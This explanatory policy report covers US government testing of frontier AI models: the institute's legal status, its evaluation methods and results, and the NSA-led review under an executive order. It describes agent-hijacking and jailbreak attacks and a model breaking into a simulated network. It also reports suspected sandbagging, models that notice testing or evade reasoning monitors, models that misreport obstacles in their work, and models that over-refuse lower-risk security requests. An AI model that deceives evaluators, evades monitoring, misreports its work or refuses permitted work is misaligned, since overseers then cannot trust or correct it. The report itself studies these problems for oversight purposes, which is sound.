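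Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a different problem in comments to the Associated Press. The administration is encouraging AI companies to set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators, and he asked what that leaves for government testers to do. One answer is that a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or end its contract, and the evaluator may need the next contract, whereas the institute does not depend on developers for its income. But the institute still needs developers' permission to see a model before release, so it is not wholly independent of them.

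### Bills to give the institute a statute

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to put the institute into law. A statute could fix the institute's tasks, make it harder to abolish and authorise money for it. But authorisation only sets an upper limit or a target. The institute cannot spend anything until Congress passes a separate appropriation, which may be smaller.

| Proposal | Money for the institute | Where it would sit | Latest known status, early December 2026 |
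|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | No figure reported | NIST | Introduced in the Senate, February 26, 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | NIST, with a study of moving it | Through the House Science Committee, June 25, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Discussion draft |

Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk reported that it would write the institute into law, make it easier to hire technical experts and require NIST to develop ways of simulating attacks on AI systems and defending against them. It would also require safeguards against the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and cyber attacks. The rest of the bill covers prize competitions, public datasets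 and cooperation with allies on standards. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced further than the other two in this Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously. It would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym CAISI. The bill would leave the institute's current work largely unchanged, but order a study of whether the institute needs more powers and whether it should move to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department.

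The bill's $20 million a year would be twice the present appropriation but less than a quarter of what the UK institute seems to receive. Obernolte called it insufficient. According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew exactly how much the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want a dispute over the amount to endanger the bill. Transformer attributed the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

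The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would change the institute most. It would have the institute license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. A frontier developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so the institute would have only indirect influence over developers. Transformer reported in the summer that the draft's preemption clause had all but ended its chances in this Congress, and that Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately.

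Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the institute out of the Commerce Department, two people told Transformer. The department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with issuing a warning about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and people with security clearances, the Pentagon knows more about military use, and the State Department knows more about diplomacy. If the institute moved to any of these, it would lose some of the trust that companies place in NIST. It would still face political pressure, since the president also appoints the heads of those departments.

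Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, told Transformer that the House committee's bill would let the institute do roughly what it does now, but somewhat better. A statute might also help it recruit by making its jobs look more secure. But neither Transformer nor Roll Call describes anything in the bills that would protect a director from dismissal or require the institute to publish its findings. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the institute to send assessments to congressional committees even when the public cannot see them. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

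## How the institute tests AI models and what it has found

The institute can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, and the institute can examine those before release only if the company agrees. Such a pre-deployment evaluation gives the developer time to fix flaws and gives officials some warning of what the model can do.

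### The agreements with developers

The institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that the institute later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for joint research and for tests before and after release. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

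NIST does not appear to have published the agreements themselves, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice the developers have promised, which versions of a model they will hand over, or how much time the institute will have for testing.

The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement. It seems to include tests both before and after release. NIST did not say how long any of them took, and the figure would count a two-day check the same as a two-month study.

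Developers have a practical reason to sign agreements with the institute. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies cannot carry out tests related to national security on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Even a company that hires its own chemists and hackers lacks access to what the government knows about foreign weapons programmes.

### An evaluation step by step

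Once there is an agreement, the developer gives the testers access to the model. NIST says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which testers want because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory step, the testers learn that the safeguard worked against one wording of the question, but not whether the model could explain the step without it. Someone who later finds a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, could use whatever abilities the model has. The testers also need the ordinary version, to see how hard it is to jailbreak.

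Testers then choose tasks. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A threat model is an account of who might attack, what they want and what they lack. If the worry is a criminal gang of mediocre hackers, testers should find out whether the AI model can supply the skills the gang lacks. A foreign intelligence service already has those skills, so speed and cost may matter more. Lynch wanted the institute to publish what it was testing for. The institute's draft guidance on benchmarks explains how to choose a test, but NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

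To test a model on a set of questions, the testers send it each question and grade the answer. Software can grade multiple-choice answers, but an expert or another AI model has to judge a long answer about chemistry. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduced a rival benchmark and scoring method, argued that automated judges lack expertise in technical subjects and rely on superficial features of the text. To test an agent, the testers set up a simulated computer network or a folder of code and connect the model to software that lets it type commands and see the results. They also limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with a higher limit.

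To interpret a model's score, testers often compare it with the scores of earlier models, which shows whether the new model adds to an existing danger. They can also compare it with the scores of human experts, but the result depends heavily on the test. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), experts got 43.3% on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79.4%. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a good laptop, also beat the experts with 53.2%, though few people would expect it to be more useful than a chemist in a laboratory. *SciHazard* similarly criticized this and other such question sets for testing the recall of facts instead of realistic misuse.

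Measuring uplift requires a different comparison, between people who attempt a task with the model's help and similar people who attempt it without that help. Such studies are slow and expensive, and researchers must use harmless substitutes because they can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon. On November 24, 2026, the institute released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to conduct these studies, with comments open until February 22, 2027.

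Finally, the testers report to the developer. The best public example is the institute's work in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described how the institute's team got early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. At first the testers thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

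OpenAI wrote that its work with the American and British institutes had improved security. The attack is a good example of what outside testers can add, since it required people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents. However, the team attacked a product already on the market, so users may have been exposed to the flaws for a time.

OpenAI did not have to act on the report. A developer can dispute a finding, delay the fix or release the model unchanged, and the institute can only tell other parts of the government. A developer can also decline to submit its next model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on vendors the developers choose. The institute is an exception, but the public has seen few of its results. The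 memo proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that a developer could not pick a lenient one.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The institute's most detailed public reports are about Chinese models, partly because the White House told it to publish evaluations of them in its AI Action Plan. On September 30, 2025, the institute released a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

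According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as the DeepSeek model and cost 35% less on average.

The security results are more useful to someone deciding whether to build on DeepSeek. In simulated hijacking attacks, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on the user's login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers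 also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking figure deserves more attention than the jailbreaking one. A hijacked agent harms the business that uses it, and the business may not know that the model is easy to hijack. Jailbreaking matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A ratio can also mislead without the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company would want to know which.

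Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support a warning about security, but they do not show that a hospital is in danger if it uses a DeepSeek model to summarise documents and the model has no access to email or passwords.

In April 2026 the institute tested a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on May 1, explains the method more fully. The testers ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check their setup, they reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark. They had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

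| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
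| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Combined ability score | All | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The institute compared the models using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school examinations, because a simple average of these percentages would treat an easy benchmark like a hard one. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). This chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability exceeds difficulty. The institute estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It did this for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subjects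 equal weight.

Every 200 points in the combined scores triple a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6, which scores about 200 points higher, should solve it about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek, about 93% of the time.

The institute then plotted ability against release date for the best American and Chinese models. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Most of this difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek matches or slightly beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but falls far behind on PortBench, the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2.

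There are good reasons to trust the institute's choice of benchmarks over DeepSeek's. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on them, and developers tend to report the tests on which they do well. The eight-month figure is still less certain than it sounds. The institute built two of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps, and it had not yet published a full description of PortBench. The one hacking benchmark makes up a fifth of the weight, and the testers estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the challenges. The figure also combines abilities that differ greatly in their importance to national security. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the most relevant row is hacking, where GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many challenges as DeepSeek.

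The results also depend on which models the institute compared. It measured DeepSeek's lag against models that American companies had released to the public, which excluded Mythos because Anthropic was withholding it at the time. DeepSeek was therefore probably further behind the best American model, released or not. For the cost comparison, the institute excluded American models that were significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks the institute could compare, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

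A single model is arguably too little evidence for a claim about American prices, and a buyer might also want to see other Chinese models in the comparison. The institute also counted only the cost of tasks that both models solved, so a model that often runs up high costs on tasks it fails would look cheaper than it is. But the finding counts in favour of the institute's independence, because Lutnick had celebrated a report seven months earlier in which the American model was cheaper, and the institute now published the opposite result.

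The 2026 evaluation has no figures for hijacking, jailbreaking or propaganda. A company can use it to judge how capable and cheap V4 Pro is, but not whether the model is safer than the DeepSeek models of 2025.

### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers and governments, released a chemistry benchmark, DualChem. Scale had worked on it with the institute under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the institute chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. Scale published the results, so they are the company's findings, not an official assessment.

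The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts wrote or selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same answer might help a chemist make a useful material or help somebody else make a dangerous one.

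Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way, so the best models are clearly better than the typical one, but a two-point gap between models could easily be due to chance.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said her team did not find the expected pattern of refusals, in which models refuse most often when a question carries high risk and little benefit, and answer most readily when the reverse is true. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

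*CyberDualEval* (2026) found that refusals were also only weakly linked to risk in cybersecurity, but there the models tended to refuse too much. It tested ten models on 1,290 stages of hacking tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, including 157 requests for demonstrations that the researchers rated as lower-risk. Another closed model, Opus 4.8, refused 93.0% of the lower-risk demonstrations but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. A safeguard that blocks every request stops attackers, but also the security staff who need to check whether a flaw is real. The researchers recorded only one attempt at each stage, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

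Scale's researchers wanted to know how much uplift a model could give a novice, but DualChem, like other benchmarks, measures this poorly. A model that is right two-thirds of the time might even mislead a novice who cannot spot the wrong answers, while an expert could find it useful.

Scale has kept the questions private because models do better on tests that developers have seen. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government wanted. Scale has a commercial interest in doing so, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a large stake in the company in 2025. Both facts are reasons for the institute to repeat some of the tests itself, though neither makes the results wrong.

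### What these tests cannot show

In December 2026 the UK institute published the results of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building. They had expected no model released that year to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded on every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Tests on easier networks alone would not have shown how far the newer models could go. The institute described the results as a minimum because the models had behaved in ways that suggested further abilities.

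The same test may overstate the danger in other ways. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the institute tested lacked the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and nobody was watching for intruders, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relayed a Guardian report. The test therefore could not show whether the model would have escaped notice. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones.

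Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about new models. If every new model solves a task, that task cannot show which model is more dangerous. Recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risks, so an average over the whole benchmark could understate progress on the tasks that matter most.

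A more troubling problem is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety and capabilities report it published with the model in November 2026, disclosed more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi worried that a slight fall in some biology scores might be sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. He had no direct evidence, and an ordinary loss of ability would look the same. Removing a model's safeguards does not solve this, because a model that no longer refuses can still deliberately answer poorly. Testers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

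Many tests of agents record only whether the agent reached its goal. If an agent has to repair a program and the grader checks only whether the program runs, the agent passes even if it copied a password from a file it had no reason to open. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, so a grader who relies on an agent's own summary may miss such behavior.

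Scoring only the outcome can also hide a danger. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps in an attack scores zero, although a human hacker might easily supply the tenth. *CyberDualEval* dealt with this by dividing each task into stages and saving the agent's work at the end of each. Testers can also read the complete record of what an agent did, but a 15-hour run leaves a very long record, and a small staff cannot read many such records closely.

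### Findings credited to the American and British institutes

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to NIST. The US institute does not appear to have published a full evaluation of an American frontier model since. Its later public reports have included American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

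Transformer found a similar imbalance in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, which credit the UK institute, but not the American one, with finding vulnerabilities. The sample is small, with only two developers and a few models, and the American institute did find vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI described that work in a separate post about two months after the test, so a reader who looked only at system cards could easily have missed it.

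Timing may explain some of the difference. A developer usually publishes a system card on the day it releases a model, so the card cannot include anything that testers find later. The American institute tested one of the Anthropic models late, which may be why the test is not in the card. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, so American work may have contributed to a finding that a developer credited to the British institute.

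Some American findings may be classified, or may concern abilities rather than flaws that a developer can fix. If the institute discovers that a model knows something secret about nuclear weapons, the developer cannot publish the details. But secrecy is not a complete explanation, because a developer can state in a system card that a government tester found a serious weakness, and that it has been fixed, without describing the weakness. OpenAI gave more detail than that about ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and developers disclose such findings from the UK institute, which also handles sensitive work. In June 2026 the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments, though testing continued. It is unclear whether the administration also discouraged developers from mentioning what the institute had told them.

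The gap is therefore probably due partly to unpublished work and partly to the British institute's larger budget and staff. The developers could help settle the question by publishing how many weaknesses each institute reported to them and how many of those they have fixed. Publishing these numbers would not help an attacker.

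## Classified testing and the role of the NSA

Some tests have to be secret because writing and grading them requires classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need correct answers to compare with the model's, and American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone produces it. The grades are sensitive too, because telling a developer that the model got question 12 right confirms the model's answer to the developer and to anyone who steals the report. Biology is more open because scientists publish most of their research, but a list of the published steps that matter most to a weapon could still save an attacker a lot of work.

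In cybersecurity, the classified information is often what the government knows about its adversaries. Suppose the NSA has learned how a foreign intelligence service breaks into electricity companies. It can build a simulated network with the same weaknesses and test whether an AI model breaks in using the same method. If the test became public, the foreign service could work out what the NSA knew, and perhaps how it had found out.

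Test results can also be dangerous to disclose, though often only temporarily. A report that a model has found a flaw in widely used software helps attackers until the maker fixes it. The threshold for passing a test also needs protection, because a developer who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

Secrecy makes testing harder. Most frontier models run on their developers' servers, so a tester who typed a classified question into one would be sending a secret to a private company. Either the developer must install the model on a classified network, or testers must make do with unclassified questions that resemble the real ones. Mistakes are also harder to catch, because only people with the right clearance can look for them.

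### What each agency brings

On November 20, 2024, the federal institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring this scattered knowledge together. Its members develop new tests, assess risks jointly and attack models to find their weaknesses, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The institute chairs the taskforce, and the first outside members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

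NIST's announcement does not specify how the agencies will divide the work, but their usual jobs suggest what each might do. The Energy Department joined with ten of its national laboratories. The department's laboratories include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can grade a model's answers about such weapons. The NSA studies foreign hackers and defends secret networks, so it can judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-protected target. Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, works with the companies that run power grids, water systems and hospitals, and knows what old or fragile equipment they depend on. NIH has biologists who can judge whether a laboratory procedure would work and at which step a beginner would fail. Much of their knowledge is unclassified, but the institute would struggle to hire enough people with this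 expertise itself.

TRAINS began under President Biden and continued after the change of administration. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, though that number does not show how much testing they do together. The arrangement spares developers some duplication, because a government nuclear scientist can test a model under the agreement its developer has already signed with the institute. But the institute's director ranks far below a cabinet secretary and cannot make another department lend its experts.

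### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The institute chairs TRAINS, but Trump gave it no named role in his June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity. Section 3 put the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through the CISA director) in charge of designing a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. The order requires them to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The NSA director has a separate list of people to consult before deciding whether a model is covered.

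| Body | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead | No named role |
| NSA | Joint lead, for the Defense Department | Decides |
| CISA | Joint lead, for Homeland Security | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST | Consulted, for the Commerce Department | No named role |

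Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* listed NIST among the agencies building the benchmark, but NIST's formal role is only to advise. It could still have real influence, since it has written more about designing such tests than the Treasury has, but the three lead departments can ignore its advice.

The order does not make clear what the Director of NSA decides. The departments are to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered, and the next sentence begins, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This could mean that the director chooses the threshold, decides which models pass it, or both. It is usually read to mean that the director at least decides about individual models. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its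 model scored.

Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, mainly to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The public release comes later, and the order sets no minimum time between the two releases.

An earlier draft had a 90-day period. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

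The thirty-day review period is long enough to run tests that already exist. The British institute's hardest cyber test took about 15 hours a run, but its staff needed five months to build the simulated network. If a new model has an unexpected ability, American testers are unlikely to have time to design a good test for it.

### One model's path through the process

Imagine that a company is training a closed model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs factories. Under the order, it would go through these steps:

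1. The company asks officials whether Heron is likely to be covered. It may decline to ask.
2. Officials run the classified benchmark on Heron. They need the company's help while the model is unreleased, so the company may decline. After release, the NSA could test Heron as any customer could, though the public version's safeguards might get in the way.
3. The NSA director consults the other officials and decides that Heron is a covered frontier model. The company may not decline this label, and the order gives it no right of appeal.
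4. The government asks for 30 days of access. The company may decline, or may offer ten days instead.
5. Officials and the company choose the trusted partners together. The company may decline the government's help and make its own list.
6. The company releases Heron to its partners and later to the public. It needs no permission under the order, which rules out using section 3 to create a licensing requirement.

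Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that a company "can't decline the label", which depends on a benchmark it cannot see or contest. He is right about the text, although the NSA would find it hard to label an unreleased model it had never tested. The label alone imposes no duties, but it could matter to customers or investors, and to other officials who do have legal powers over the company.

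Some critics doubt that the process is voluntary because of those other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company wrote that it had done this at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become permanent, according to The National (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argued that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It also cited an Axios report that officials had given OpenAI "the green light" for a full release in July.

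The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that an administration official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the administration gives no "approvals for AI releases". This accurately describes the order, but a company that has seen officials take a competitor's product off the market may agree to a request it could legally refuse. OpenAI's statement shows that the government made such a request, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

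### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete and had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official said the lack of classification did not mean the government would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

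The next day White House staff showed the framework to a group of companies, which also included Meta and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reported that the framework covered only closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national-security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would review each model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

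That definition differs from the order's definition, which depends on cyber capabilities alone and does not exclude open-weight models. The framework may describe which models a developer should offer for testing, while the classified threshold determines which of them the NSA labels. If so, a developer could offer a model in good faith and learn only later whether the rules apply to it.

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model. This restriction would be significant because developers use unreleased models in their own work, and this can be dangerous. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the phrase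 might refer only to government employees, and the question can't be settled without the framework's text.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine something close to the real product, including its safeguards. But they would see the model only after the company had used it internally for weeks or months, and shortly before a launch that the company would be reluctant to postpone.

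The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending it to these models. There is a good argument for doing so, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, and the institute can test those only after release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. That difficulty does not justify leaving out open-weight models from American companies. Nolan reported that companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some argued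 that leaving these models out could hurt their makers, because customers might favour closed models that seem to have government approval.

Companies that were not at the August meeting know less about the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Even those who attended could not copy or photograph the document. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models were covered. One source said the government was in effect telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

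*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by October 13. The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark's questions and threshold secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the address developers should write to or the rules that protect a company's trade secrets during a review. Publishing the address and the rules would make it easier for smaller companies to take part.

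### Whether any model has gone through the framework

The best public evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its own safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the US government was among a small group of testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Lutnick interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a G20 event in North Carolina. Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

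The government reviewed Astra after finishing the framework, but it is less clear that officials followed the framework's steps. "Critical" is OpenAI's label, and neither the company nor the NSA appears to have said that the director designated Astra a covered frontier model. Altman also had good reason to be polite about officials whose cooperation he needed. OpenAI could confirm how long the review lasted and whether it led to any changes without revealing anything about the benchmark.

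The government saw GPT-5.6 before release, but this is not evidence that the framework works. OpenAI described the model's limited launch in June as a short-term step while the company and the administration developed a repeatable process.

### Checks on the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, and the director has to consult several officials about each decision. This offers some protection against a careless decision, but all of those officials work for the same president, and those the director consults have no veto.

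The NSA also uses flaws in foreign systems to gather intelligence, so a model that finds such flaws is valuable to it as well as dangerous. The agency may therefore want early access for reasons unrelated to whether the public release is safe. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but outsiders would be unlikely to see it if it had. The Congressional Research Service also raised the concern that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in government systems will attract attackers.

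Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, told Fortune that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's classified information for the hardest tests, but it could make the final decision itself and publish its reasons, except for any classified details.

Liu's proposal would leave the decision with the security agencies but add outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are private or university-run organisations that do research for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Liu suggested four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements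 restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The process would resemble FedRAMP, in which an outside assessor examines a cloud service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it.

An extra assessor takes time and money. Liu replied that the cost would be manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time is a bigger problem if the assessor has to finish within each model's 30-day review. It would be easier for the centres to check the benchmark itself, perhaps once or twice a year.

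These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking its main customer's work. The other three would be better choices, though they too rely on the Defense Department. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to accuse the NSA of acting in its own interest.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

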